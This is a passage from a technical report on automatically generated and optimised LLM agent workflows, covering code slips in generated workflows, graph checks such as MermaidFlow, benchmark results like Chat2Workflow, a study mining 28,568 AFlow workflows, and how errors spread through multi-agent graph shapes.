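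The budget also matters when comparing optimisers with simpler methods. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic harness optimisation with simple repeated attempts, using comparable amounts of feedback and computation. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the optimised harnesses did no better than the simple methods and generalised poorly to new tasks. However, optimising a harness for each task beat the search baseline by 80% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on the games in EdgeBench.

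## Generated workflow code that fails, or runs and does the wrong thing

A workflow can score badly in a search because its design is poor or because the model made a small mistake when writing the code. Some mistakes prevent Python from parsing the program, so nothing runs. Others crash it partway through. The rest let it finish normally but return a wrong answer.

The table gives five constructed examples, each of which changes one line of the coding workflow from the first section.

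| Changed line | Slip | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `best = awiat vote(request, drafts)` | Misspelt keyword | Python rejects the file and no step runs |
| `best = await votes(request, drafts)` | Misspelt operator | Every request crashes, after the user has paid for three drafts |
| `result = run_test(request, best)` | Missing `await` | Every request crashes on the next line |
| `return await repiar(request, best, result.error)` | Misspelt operator | Only requests whose chosen draft fails its test crash |
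| `return await repair(best, best, result.error)` | The draft takes the place of the request | The workflow finishes, but the repairing model never receives the task |

The keyword `await` makes the program wait for an operator to finish. Without it, `result` holds a call that hasn't started instead of a test result, so the program crashes when it looks up `result.passed`.

The misspelt `repiar` could easily go unnoticed in a trial, because Python looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it. If 90% of chosen drafts pass their test, a trial on five requests has a 59% chance of never reaching the repair step. A linter, which inspects code without running it, would find this error.

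It wouldn't find the mistake in the last row, because the repair operator receives text, which is the type it expects. The model receives a faulty program and an error message, and it may well guess the task from the function's name. The mistake would then lower the workflow's score a little instead of causing an obvious failure.

### Workflows that pass and workflows that work

Companies often build workflows on platforms such as Dify and Coze, where users connect ready-made nodes on a canvas. *Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 language models could write such workflows from a description. The benchmark has 27 tasks of two to four rounds each. In one, the user first asks for a workflow that writes a study plan, then changes the request to a full tutorial, written chapter by chapter. The tasks contain 79 instructions in total, each with three test cases.

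The benchmark has two measures:

$$\text{pass rate}=\frac{\text{instructions whose workflow passes every check}}{79},\qquad \text{resolve rate}=\frac{\text{test cases solved}}{237}$$

To pass, a response must have the required format, convert into a file the platform can import, and use the input and output variables the user named. GPT-5.1 then checks that the parts of the response are consistent and that the workflow contains the essential nodes. To solve a test case, the workflow must run without errors and produce files of the right type, and GPT-5.1 must confirm that any text in the output meets the requirements. If the output consists only of files, the right file type is enough, so the test case would count as solved even if a document had the wrong contents.

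Three volunteers reviewed a sample of GPT-5.1's verdicts. All three agreed with 97.18% of those on passing and 93.09% of those on solving.

The table shows eight of the 15 models, with averages over three runs in per cent.

| Model | Pass rate | Resolve rate | Resolve rate ÷ pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 80.17 | 60.20 | 0.75 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 71.31 | 47.96 | 0.67 |
| GLM-4.7 | 69.20 | 46.55 | 0.67 |
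| GPT-5.2 | 67.51 | 47.40 | 0.70 |
| GLM-4.6 | 62.45 | 35.02 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.26 | 34.46 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-480B | 42.19 | 19.13 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 13.92 | 6.61 | 0.47 |

All 15 models had a lower resolve rate than pass rate, by 18 points on average. This gap can mislead, because a model that rarely passes can't have a large one. If only passing workflows go on to the second stage, the last column is the share of test cases that a passing workflow solves. GPT-5.1 has a smaller gap than Gemini (13 points versus 20), but Gemini's passing workflows are slightly more likely to work. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table, so the absolute rates are probably out of date.

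In the Developer category, which covers software tasks, GLM-4.6 passed more often than its successor GLM-4.7 (45.83% against 41.67%) but solved far fewer test cases (5.55% against 19.45%). Zhong and colleagues take this as evidence that training a model to follow a format doesn't guarantee usable workflows. However, the category has only three tasks, and the pass rates correspond to 11 and 10 out of 24, a difference of one workflow. The difference in solved cases is larger, at 4 against 14 out of 72, but each workflow covers three cases, so a few workflows could account for it.

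The pass rate measures more than whether a workflow can run. In one published example, Kimi-K2-Instruct drew an arrow from a loop to the first step inside it, and the platform couldn't execute the result. GLM-4.6 failed the same task because its workflow used two nodes that it hadn't declared in its list, an inconsistency in the response that might not have stopped the workflow from running.

Zhong and colleagues also tried a repair loop, which gives the model up to five attempts and automatically fixes four common errors: stray code markers, malformed JSON, nodes in an impossible order, and a node list that doesn't match the workflow. This raised the resolve rate by 6.05 points for GPT-5.2 and 4.78 for GPT-5.1. The loop came with extra guidelines and summaries of the variables from earlier rounds, so it's unclear how much the repairs contributed. All four fixes address errors that would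 stop a workflow from passing, so a workflow that runs but does the wrong thing needs a different remedy.

In an older measurement from 2025 that looked only at structure, Marquez Ayala and colleagues found errors in 17.3% of the workflows that GPT-4o wrote for 108 requests and in 12% of those that Llama-3.3-70B wrote for the same requests. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored almost the same on similarity to the reference workflows, but GPT-4o fell well behind when the team gave every broken workflow a score of zero.

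### Checking the graph before it becomes code

*MermaidFlow* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent such errors by having the optimiser edit a graph instead of Python. The graph uses Mermaid, a simple text language for diagrams. The drafting, voting and testing steps of the coding workflow would look roughly like this:

```
PROBLEM --> |problem| DRAFT_1
PROBLEM --> |problem| DRAFT_2
PROBLEM --> |problem| DRAFT_3
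DRAFT_1 --> VOTE
DRAFT_2 --> VOTE
DRAFT_3 --> VOTE
VOTE --> |solution| TEST
PROBLEM --> |problem| TEST
TEST --> RETURN
class VOTE ScEnsembleOp
class TEST TestOp
```

The language is declarative, so the text lists the nodes and connections without specifying how to run them. The `class` lines give each node one of six types: entry and exit points, general model calls, code generation, code execution for mathematics, voting, and testing. The type determines what a node accepts and returns, and which Python call it becomes.

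New workflows come from edits to old ones. An edit can change a node's prompt, add or delete a node, redirect an arrow, replace part of the graph, or combine parts of two graphs. Each edit has a condition that is meant to keep the graph valid. To insert a node $v$ on the arrow from $a$ to $b$, for example, the types must fit on both sides:

$$T_{\text{out}}(a)=T_{\text{in}}(v),\qquad T_{\text{out}}(v)=T_{\text{in}}(b)$$

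If every permitted edit keeps a valid graph valid, then any series of those edits does too. Zheng and colleagues call this property transformation invariance.

In each of 20 rounds, the program uses a formula much like AFlow's to sample one or two earlier workflows. GPT-4o-mini then writes four new candidates and selects the one it rates most promising. In one example from HumanEval, the search combined a workflow that had added a test with another that had more varied drafts.

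The guarantee holds only if the model applies the edits correctly, and GPT-4o-mini sometimes doesn't. A checker therefore inspects the new graph before it becomes code. Its five rules are:

1. The graph has a problem node and a return node.
2. Every node lies on a path from the problem to the return node.
3. The problem and return nodes have the interface type.
4. Every other node has a type from the permitted list.
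5. Every voting node has at least two inputs.

Mermaid's own compiler then checks the syntax. If the graph fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again.

These checks are weaker than the theory. None of the five rules compares the types at the two ends of an arrow, and Mermaid's compiler, which is built to draw diagrams, has no information about what the operators accept. In the published pseudocode, the program returns the last graph when the attempts run out, even if that graph failed the checks. After the checks, GPT-4o-mini translates the graph into Python and can introduce new mistakes.

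Zheng and colleagues report that more than 90% of MermaidFlow's candidates became valid Python, while AFlow's direct edits to Python produced executable code only about half the time. Both methods used GPT-4o-mini as the optimiser. The paper gives no more precise figures. MermaidFlow's retries may explain part of the difference, and giving AFlow a linter and the same number of attempts could test this. Only 3.0% of the AFlow workflows in the collection examined in the next section have invalid syntax, so many of AFlow's failures may be programs that parse and then crash. However, a different optimiser may have written the workflows in that collection.

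The effect on accuracy was much smaller. MermaidFlow averaged 80.75% on four benchmarks, against 78.67% for AFlow. On MBPP its lead was 0.64 points, or about two of 341 problems. A small gain makes sense for a task-level method, because broken candidates use up search rounds but are discarded before anyone uses the final workflow. In a query-level method, each broken workflow is a failed request unless the system tries again, so a check before execution should help more there.

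The graph language also limits how workflows can be expressed, because MermaidFlow's definition of a valid graph excludes cycles. A workflow that repairs a program until it passes would have to contain the loop within an operator or use a separate node for each repetition.

### Fixed call formats and small edits

A generator can also keep writing Python under tighter rules. Some crashes happen because operators return their results in different forms. In MermaidFlow's generated code, a general model call stores its text under the name "response", while the operator that runs Python stores its result under "output". A model that confuses the two names writes a program that parses but crashes when run.

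Yuan and colleagues made this mistake less likely in FlowBank. Five of its six operators return plain text, and the test operator returns a result with named parts. The optimiser's prompt lists every operator's arguments and return value and gives an example call. The prompt also forbids new operators, loops that repeat more than five times and graphs with more than eight nodes.

The same prompt requires the optimiser to always return the test operator's version of the program, which may include corrections. RobustFlow's workflow for the binary-numbers exercise would have broken this rule. But a model can ignore instructions in a prompt.

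FlowBank also limits each edit to five lines of code and prompt text. The limit rises to ten later in the search, when the optimiser looks for workflows that differ from the existing ones and structural changes need more lines.

*WirelessAgent++* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets the same five-line limit in an AFlow-style search for workflows that manage wireless networks. The program rejects an edit before running the workflow if the edit repeats a known failure or contains a pattern that has lowered scores before. Separate rules advise the optimiser to make only small changes to prompt wording when a workflow scores 65% or more, and structural changes when it scores below 50%.

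A small edit leaves most of a working program alone and makes it easier to tell which change caused a drop in the score. It can still introduce a mistake, since every slip in the table at the start of this section changes just one line. Allowing only small edits can also keep the search from reaching a better design if the intermediate versions score badly. Still, a small change can have a large effect. On a set of wireless-engineering homework problems, validation accuracy rose from 62.44% to 80.86% when the optimiser added a step that checks the arithmetic by running code.

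Tong and colleagues removed several parts of the method one at a time but did not test the five-line limit separately. Without the advisory rules, validation accuracy fell from 81.78% to 80.34%, a difference of about five of 348 problems. Repeated searches can differ by more than that, so the benefit of the rules is uncertain.

Replacing a model call with ordinary code removes one possible source of error. In a task about dividing network capacity, the optimiser first used a model to decide how to call a tool that predicts signal quality. It later replaced this step with code that calls the tool directly, so the same input always gives the same prediction and no model can garble the arguments. The workflow's score rose from 90.5% to 92.18%, although the optimiser also improved the prompt at the same time.

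### What static checks miss

A static check, which examines a workflow without running it, can confirm that every operator exists and that every node has a connection. But most operators take and return text, so a step that receives the wrong text still passes the check.

MermaidFlow's best workflow for MATH contains a mistake of this kind. Six steps solve the problem independently, a vote picks one solution, and a final step refines it. The prompt for the final step begins "Given the mathematical problem and the solutions generated", but the code passes that step only the winning solution. The graph still satisfies all five rules, because the final step's node has a permitted type and lies on a path from the problem to the answer.

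The damage is probably limited. Five of the six solving prompts ask the model to state the problem first, so the refining step usually receives the problem indirectly. The sixth solver runs Python and returns the program's output, so if that solution wins the vote, the refining step may have little more than a number to work with.

The best workflow for GSM8K has a similar fault. Its last step should solve the problem with code, but it receives the winning solution instead of the problem. The paper's instructions for writing graphs require this input to come from the problem node, but the checker has no rule enforcing this. MermaidFlow still scored 92.39% on GSM8K, so a wrong connection doesn't always do visible harm.

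FlowBank's bank for MBPP includes a workflow that closely resembles the last constructed example. If a program fails its test, the workflow calls a model up to three times to fix it. According to the published description, each attempt uses the failed program and the error trace, but the code passes only the program, without the error or the original problem. FlowBank's selector uses an embedding of this description to decide which requests to send to the workflow, so the mistake could also affect which workflow a user gets.

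All three mistakes involve a missing input, which a static check could find with the right rule, such as "every repair step must receive the original problem". It's much harder to write a rule that checks whether a prompt gives the right instructions or whether a test covers the case that matters. Finding those errors requires running the workflow on tasks with known answers, including some that trigger rarely used branches.

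### Rewriting code without changing its behaviour

Programmers often change code in ways that shouldn't affect the result, such as renaming a variable, or swapping the two branches of an "if" and negating its condition. Such a change doesn't affect how orchestration code runs, because the program makes the same calls in the same order. But it could affect a model that reads the code, such as AFlow's optimiser when it edits an earlier workflow.

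Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, tested how rewriting code without changing its behavior affects coding agents. They rewrote the software that the agents had to repair but not the agents' own orchestration, so their results are only indirect evidence about generated workflows.

A program applied three randomly chosen transformations, from a set of 14, to each copy of the software. Some transformations imitate routine tidying, while others add code that never runs. To check that behaviour stayed the same, Mahmud and colleagues applied every transformation throughout three projects with about 43,000 tests, and no test result changed.

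Four models were each tested with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and pass its actions to the computer. Each pairing attempted each of 54 repair tasks 20 times on the original software and once on each of 20 rewritten copies, for 17,280 runs in total.

The success rate fell in 13 of 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Six of the drops were statistically significant, and the largest was 6.7 percentage points. If rewriting had no effect, about one of the 16 results would be significant by chance. Three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the largest drop.

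No model was consistently the most robust. On one benchmark, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE agent, the simpler scaffold, but 5.2 with OpenCode. On both benchmarks, the four models lost fewer points on average with the simpler scaffold. Even when the agents succeeded, they often cost more to run on the rewritten software, by up to 23%.

The execution traces show how harmless code can mislead an agent. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a keyword from the bug report and found several unused lines that contained it. In another, a test failed on code that contained a split piece of text, one of the 14 transformations. Kimi K2.5 blamed the failure on the split text and submitted its own incorrect repair without trying to correct the repair.

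Rewriting code lowered performance more in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), where the agents' average success rate fell from 32.8% on the original code to 19.1% on transformed versions. That experiment also changed the code under analysis, not the agents' orchestration. A similar test for workflow optimisers would give the optimiser several equivalent versions of one workflow and compare its edits with those it makes when given identical code each time.

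## Changing operators, prompts and models: evidence from 28,568 workflows

Swapping an operator, shortening a prompt or moving to a different model usually changes what a workflow does, unlike renaming a variable. To learn which of these changes matter, researchers need many workflows that differ in these ways and attempt the same tasks. Each AFlow search produces about 20 such workflows but returns only the best one and discards the rest.

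In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran AFlow about 1,700 times with new operators and tasks. They kept all the workflows these runs generated and looked for features that the better ones had in common.

### How the collection came about

The tasks come from Enigmata, a set of logic and number puzzles such as Sudoku and magic squares. For each puzzle type, one program generates puzzles at a chosen difficulty and another marks every answer right or wrong, so no model has to judge the results. The agents had no tools, not even a code interpreter.

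Cadet and colleagues used 30 puzzle types, each at two or three difficulty levels, with a fixed set of 20 puzzles for each level. GPT-5.4 wrote the workflows, and GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano ran them. Either of the two smaller models could serve as the workers, and either could serve as the agent that combines their answers, so they tested all four pairs. For each condition (a puzzle type, a difficulty and a pair of models), they ran five separate searches of 20 rounds, and each round produced one workflow of at most 20 model calls.

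The 1,701 completed searches produced 34,020 workflows, but 1,031 were missing or couldn't run. The team also dropped four types of sliding-tile puzzle because no workflow solved one. That left 28,568 workflows on 26 puzzle types. Running the workflows cost roughly $4,450, not counting the calls to GPT-5.4 that wrote them.

Most of these workflows are poor, with an average score of 0.168 out of 1. The average workflow solved 30% of the Sudoku puzzles, while a single call to GPT-5.4-mini solved 55%. When Cadet and colleagues compare workflows with single calls, they report much higher "mean" scores for the workflows, such as 0.891 on a navigation puzzle where all workflows average 0.561. The higher figure is probably the average of each search's best workflow, which selection bias would inflate.

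### The six operators

In AFlow's original experiments, an operator was usually one kind of action, such as testing a program. Here each operator is a pattern of communication between model calls. In the table, $n$ is the number of workers, $r$ the number of rounds and $k$ the number of prompts in a list.

| Operator | How it works | Model calls | Mean score | Mean cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
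| Sequential | One agent goes through a list of prompts and sees its previous output each time | $kr$ | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Star | Workers solve the puzzle alone, and an aggregator combines their answers once | $n+1$ | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| SharedMemory | Workers take turns adding to one document, and an aggregator answers from it | $nr+1$ | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Debate | Workers read each other's proposals and revise their own, and an aggregator decides | $nr+1$ | 0.18 | 0.13 |
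| StarWithCoordinator | A coordinator instructs the workers, reads their answers and gives new instructions | $(n+1)r$ | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| DebateWithModerator | A debate in which a moderator comments after every round | $(n+1)r$ | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The scores and costs are averages over all workflows that contain the operator, and each cost covers a set of 20 puzzles. Many workflows contain more than one operator because the optimiser can chain them. The most common combination, 16% of the collection, is a Star followed by a Sequential step, which can, for example, check the combined answer.

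With three workers and two rounds, SharedMemory and Debate both make seven calls. Debate's workers can run in parallel within a round, so its calls take three stages, whereas SharedMemory's take seven because its workers write to a shared document and must run one at a time.

### From workflow files to contrasts

Workflows from one search are closely related, because each is an edit of an earlier one. If a workflow were in the training data and its edited copy in the test data, a statistical model could predict the copy's score from its similarity to the original. Cadet and colleagues therefore put all workflows from the same search into the same group, using 19,822 for training, 4,278 for validation and 4,468 for the final test.

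A coding agent then proposed features that a program can read from a workflow's files, such as the first operator or the length of the prompts. It used them to predict the workflow's score, aiming for accuracy on the validation group with as few features as possible. Early on, the agent used the search round number, which predicts the score because later workflows tend to descend from better ones. It also tried the average training score for each puzzle type and difficulty. Neither feature describes the workflow's design, so the team hid the round numbers and banned features based on scores.

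After 300 trials, the team had 70 candidate features to check. For each puzzle type $p$, they computed the contrast

$$\Delta_p=\bar s_p(\text{with the feature})-\bar s_p(\text{without it})$$

where $\bar s_p$ is the mean score of the workflows in that group. For a quantity such as prompt length, "with" means above the median for that puzzle type. The published result for a feature is the median of $\Delta_p$ over the puzzle types. For workflows that start with a Star, for example, the held-out contrasts run from −0.111 on Campsite, a grid puzzle, to +0.147 on ZebraLogic, a deduction puzzle. The middle two of the 12 values are −0.058 and −0.032, so the median is −0.045.

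Puzzles that almost every workflow fails would pull the median towards zero. The team therefore kept only the puzzle types on which a statistical model explained more than 5% of the variance in validation scores and its predictions had a rank correlation above 0.30 with those scores. Only 13 of the 26 types met both thresholds. Each contrast also needed at least 20 workflows on each side, which excluded a few more puzzle types from the held-out results.

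### Results on the held-out searches

An effect counts as clear in this table if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Feature | Training median | Clear in training | Held-out median | Clear in held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with isolated parallel solvers (Star) | −0.036 | 7 of 13 | −0.045 | 4 of 12 |
| Uses a shared document | +0.072 | 10 of 13 | +0.135 | 6 of 10 |
| Longer prompt templates | +0.073 | 11 of 13 | +0.118 | 6 of 13 |
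| More named placeholders in the prompts | +0.102 | 9 of 13 | +0.059 | 7 of 13 |

No puzzle type showed a clear effect in the opposite direction.

The result for Star has the weakest statistical support. Its held-out p-value is 0.038, without a correction for the 70 features tested, and three or four of 70 features with no effect would reach 0.05 by chance. Still, 11 of the 12 held-out contrasts are negative and the training searches agree, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Cadet and colleagues point to earlier work by Kim and colleagues on how errors grow when agents don't coordinate. The coding workflow at the start of this report also begins with isolated drafts, but it can test its chosen program, which the puzzle solvers couldn't do. Star isn't the worst choice here, since workflows made of a Star alone average 0.15, against 0.09 for a Sequential chain alone.

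Workflows that use a shared document score 0.135 higher than workflows without one, but the paper's abstract presents this figure as the lead of shared documents over debate. Over the whole collection, workflows with SharedMemory score 0.05 higher than workflows with Debate, and among workflows with only one operator, the gap is 0.08. Workflows with a shared document also cost nearly twice as much as those with a debate, so some of the gain may come from the extra text the models read and write. Giving debate workflows the same budget would test this.

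The median effect of a shared document is also higher in the held-out searches (0.135) than in the training searches (0.072), almost entirely because the held-out median excludes three puzzle types with too few workflows. Their training effects were no larger than the median, and without them the training median is 0.138. The 0.072 figure is therefore a better guide to all 13 types.

For prompts, the number of placeholders has the larger median in training and length has the larger one in the held-out searches, so the data don't show which matters more. The number of placeholders also depends on the operator. A Star worker's prompt can use only the placeholder for the puzzle, while a SharedMemory worker's prompt can also use those for the document, the worker's number and the round. So a workflow may have more placeholders simply because it has a shared document.

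### What prompt text adds to the prediction

To measure how well features predict scores, Cadet and colleagues use explained variance,

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(m_i-\hat m_i)^2}{\sum_i(m_i-\bar m)^2}$$

where $m_i$ is the score of workflow $i$, $\hat m_i$ the predicted score and $\bar m$ the average score. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. With eight features of the operator graph and its code, $R^2$ reached 0.521 on the validation searches. With 27 features that also covered the prompts, it reached 0.638. The unexplained part fell from 0.479 to 0.362, or by about a quarter. Two workflows with the same graph features can therefore have quite different scores, and their prompts help predict which is better.

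The 52% reflects the puzzle type and difficulty as well as the graph, because the prediction uses all three. Success varied widely between puzzles: the average workflow solved 70% of the puzzles in one variety of Sudoku but 0.3% of the Skyscraper puzzles. Comparing this prediction with one from puzzle type and difficulty alone would show how much the graph adds. Both figures are probably also slightly too high, because the agent used the validation searches to choose its features.

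### When the prompt loses the puzzle

Suppose three workers each solve a Sudoku and an aggregator picks the best solution. The aggregator's template might read:

```
Here are three solutions: {worker_outputs}
Pick the best one for this puzzle: {problem}
```

When the workflow runs, the program replaces each name in braces with the actual text. Now suppose the optimiser shortens the template:

```
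Here are three solutions: {worker_outputs}
Pick the best one.
```

The graph still has three workers and an aggregator, joined by the same arrows, so comparing only operators and arrows would give a perfect similarity score. Yue and colleagues classify prompts as parameters of a node, separate from the workflow's structure. But if the template is the aggregator's only source of information, the aggregator no longer receives the puzzle. It can check that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9, but not that a solution keeps the puzzle's given digits, so it would accept a correct solution to a different Sudoku.

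Removing `{problem}` would do less damage in the system that Cadet and colleagues tested, because every call also receives the original task. The removal would delete a repetition of the puzzle or change where it appears in the prompt, so the +0.059 for placeholders probably doesn't come mainly from agents that never saw the puzzle. The loss is more serious in workflows that pass information only through the prompt or the operator's arguments, such as the MermaidFlow and FlowBank workflows whose refining or repairing step didn't receive the problem.

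A misspelt placeholder crashes the program because it has no value assigned to it. The 1,031 workflows that the team removed typically contained undefined placeholders or references to deleted prompts. Each extra placeholder adds another chance of such an error, but the comparison doesn't capture this risk because it includes only workflows that ran.

Missing instructions about the form of an answer can do similar damage. *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SWIFT, a method in which GPT-4o-mini writes a workflow for a new benchmark in one attempt, without a search. Its prompt contains example workflows from other benchmarks, general design rules and "output contracts". A contract might require a step to return "42" instead of "The answer is 42", so that the next step or the benchmark's checker can read it.

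Du and colleagues changed one part of this prompt at a time and measured the average accuracy of the resulting workflows on four benchmarks.

| Change to the generator's prompt | Average accuracy (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.04 | 55.14 |
| No design rules | 78.27 | 49.59 |
| No output contracts | 77.94 | 50.41 |
| Random names for the operators in the examples | 77.09 | 49.59 |
| Examples from a different kind of task | 73.61 | 47.74 |
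| No examples | 62.71 | 2.47 |

Without the contracts, the generator also wrote larger and more expensive workflows. Du and colleagues think it added votes and backup steps because the output format was uncertain. Changing the generator's prompt can therefore alter the graph as well as the answers.

The collapse on MATH without examples is probably also a formatting problem. A direct call to GPT-4o-mini solves 46% of these problems, so a workflow that scores 2% most likely returned answers the checker couldn't read.

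Du and colleagues conclude from the test with random names that the generator learns from its examples how the steps are arranged, not what their names mean. Average accuracy with random names is 94% of what it was with the original names, which fits that conclusion, but the names do seem to help. Du and colleagues write that the loss is under five points on every benchmark, but their results show losses of 5.6 points on MATH and 5.8 on MBPP. The generator writes one workflow per benchmark, so differences of this size may also be partly due to chance.

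### Workflows that an optimiser chose to try

SWIFT's results come from deliberate edits, whereas Cadet and colleagues compare workflows as GPT-5.4 wrote them, so their results are correlations. They call their estimates observational and don't claim that longer prompts alone cause better scores. At least three other explanations for the correlation are possible.

One possible confounder is the progress of the search. The optimiser may add instructions to the prompts from round to round while scores also rise for other reasons. Longer prompts would then be associated with better scores even if the extra text had no effect. Hiding the round number from the coding agent doesn't remove this correlation.

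The contrasts also control only for puzzle type, not for difficulty or the models. If the optimiser used shared documents more often on easy puzzles, or in searches with the stronger worker model, SharedMemory would look more effective than it is.

The optimiser may also add steps because a workflow is doing badly. One possible sign of this is that workflows in the collection with only SharedMemory average 0.25, while those that follow it with a Sequential step average 0.18. The same addition goes with a drop from 0.17 to 0.14 for Debate and from 0.15 to 0.14 for Star. However, the extra step may instead be spoiling good answers.

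Researchers could settle these questions by taking a few hundred workflows from the collection, replacing an operator or lengthening a prompt in a randomly chosen half, and rerunning them all. It would be easier to compare each workflow with the one it was edited from, since both belong to the same condition and often differ in only one respect.

The held-out confidence intervals may be too narrow as well. The standard advice for this method is at least 15 independent searches on each side of a comparison, but the held-out comparisons have between 4 and 14. All the evidence comes from one family of models solving puzzles without tools, and from the half of the puzzle types whose scores were predictable. A shared document might be less useful to agents that can run code, because they can use test results to correct mistakes they would miss in a discussion.

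*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence on how the components available to a generator affect its results. The small model Qwen3.5-4B wrote and ran workflows for questions about documents, charts, code, mathematics and finance. Bundling each agent with the tools it needs raised accuracy by 3.8 points compared with offering agents and tools separately. Letting the model create missing components raised accuracy by 4.8 points over a fixed set. Workflows written as code did best among the four notations tested, which differed by up to 3.9 points.

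A larger set of operators isn't always better, though. *Failure-Driven Workflow Refinement* (2025) warns that too many make the search inefficient and encourage useless edits, although reducing them to a minimum drastically lowered performance in its experiments.

### A different model behind the same workflow

When a team changes the executor, comparing the old workflow with a direct call to the new model shows whether the workflow still helps. Comparing the old workflow with one designed for the new model shows how much accuracy the team loses by not searching again.

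AFlow's original experiments, from 2024, included both for two of the four models below. The figures are percentages of HumanEval's programming problems solved.

| Executor | Direct call | Workflow found with GPT-4o-mini | Workflow found with DeepSeek-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0 | 94.7 | 90.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 88.6 | 93.9 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.9 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.8 | 95.4 | 94.7 |

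Both workflows helped all four models. GPT-4o-mini scored 3.9 points higher with its own workflow than with the other, and DeepSeek scored 0.8 points higher with its own. The test set has only 131 problems, so these leads correspond to about five problems for GPT-4o-mini and one for DeepSeek. Each workflow also comes from a single search.

In a newer and broader test, Du and colleagues ran SWIFT's workflows with three other models on six benchmarks and compared the results with direct calls.

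| Executor | MATH, direct call (%) | MATH, workflow (%) | Average change on six benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-fast | 44.03 | 59.05 | +11.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.11 | 66.46 | +9.94 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 58.23 | 48.35 | +0.08 |

The workflows beat direct calls in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. Both exceptions involved Gemma, whose score fell by almost 10 points on MATH and by only 0.13 points on DROP. On MATH, Grok's accuracy rose by 15 points. The MATH workflow solves each problem in several ways, takes a vote and extracts the final answer. Du and colleagues suspect that Gemma doesn't follow instructions closely enough, so that small departures add up from step to step. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B is smaller and gained 5 points. The execution traces would show at which step Gemma's correct answers are lost.

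Some of the gains may come from correcting the answer format rather than from better reasoning. Grok-4.1-fast scored lower than Qwen3-8B on mathematics when called directly, though it is unlikely to be the weaker model at mathematics. Many of its direct answers were probably correct but in a form the checker didn't accept, and the workflow fixed the form. A clear instruction about the answer format might have closed part of the gap between the direct calls and the workflow.

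In *Global Optimization and Inference-Time Region Grafting for Agentic Workflows*, Koh, Kim and colleagues (2026) moved a workflow from GPT-4o-mini to two stronger models, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, without a new search. Accuracy generally rose with each stronger model, most of all on hard science and mathematics questions. It rose little on GSM8K, where GPT-4o-mini already scored about 95%, and on HotpotQA, where finding the right documents remained the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues take the gains as a sign that the workflow adapts to stronger models. But a stronger model would improve almost any workflow, so the gains don't show that this one suits Claude particularly well. Showing that would require comparing it with a workflow designed for Claude.

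A team can also discard the old workflow and use the generator to build one for the new model. *FlowSteer* (2026) trains a generator that builds a workflow edit by edit and receives feedback from the executor after each edit. Changing the executor changes the feedback, so the generator builds a different graph. A generator trained with GPT-OSS-120B improved the results of all six executors tested, and the weaker ones gained most. Training and running with the same executor gave a further gain, so some of the benefit is lost when the generator is used with a different executor.

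Short prompts may be especially risky when the model changes. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the worked example in a prompt to the minimum one model needed, then tested the shortened prompt on five other models. The shortest prompts transferred worst, and one made for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five. Prompts that kept more of their original structure worked on more models. An optimiser that trims a workflow's prompts to save money may therefore remove text that the current model can do without but its replacement will need.

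## One faulty agent: how the shape of the graph spreads or contains errors

An agent can do bad work even in a well-designed workflow, and the damage depends partly on where that agent sits in the graph. In the coding workflow from the first section, a wrong draft may do no harm because the vote can pick another one, but a wrong repair goes straight to the user because no later step checks it.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared three shapes:

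```
Linear:         A --> B --> C
Flat:           A <--> B <--> C
Hierarchical:   A --> (B <--> C)
```

In a linear system, each agent passes its work to the next and receives no feedback. In a flat system, the agents exchange messages as equals. In a hierarchical system, a leading agent directs or judges the others, which may also exchange messages with each other.

### Chains and votes in simple probability

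Suppose a chain has $h$ steps, each step goes wrong with probability $q$ independently of the others, and no later step corrects an earlier one. The chain works only if every step works, so

$$P(\text{failure})=1-(1-q)^h$$

If each step has an error rate $q$ of 5%, a chain of six steps fails 26% of the time. If one agent is always wrong, the chain always fails. A check after each step that repairs 80% of errors would reduce $q$ to 1% and the chain's failure rate to about 6%.

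*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) fits a version of this formula to 1,012 annotated runs of multi-agent systems and estimates that about one hand-off in sixteen goes off target. ChatDev, a simulated software company, has a median of 14 hand-offs per run. The formula predicts that 59% of its runs contain a misunderstanding, close to the 62% that annotators found. For MetaGPT, another simulated company, the formula predicts 22% for four hand-offs, but annotators found 63%. So the number of hand-offs explains only some of these failures. The estimate of one in sixteen may also be too high, because a run that goes wrong tends to loop and produce more hand-offs.

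A vote works differently. Let three agents answer a yes-or-no question, each with probability $p=0.8$ of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)=0.896$$

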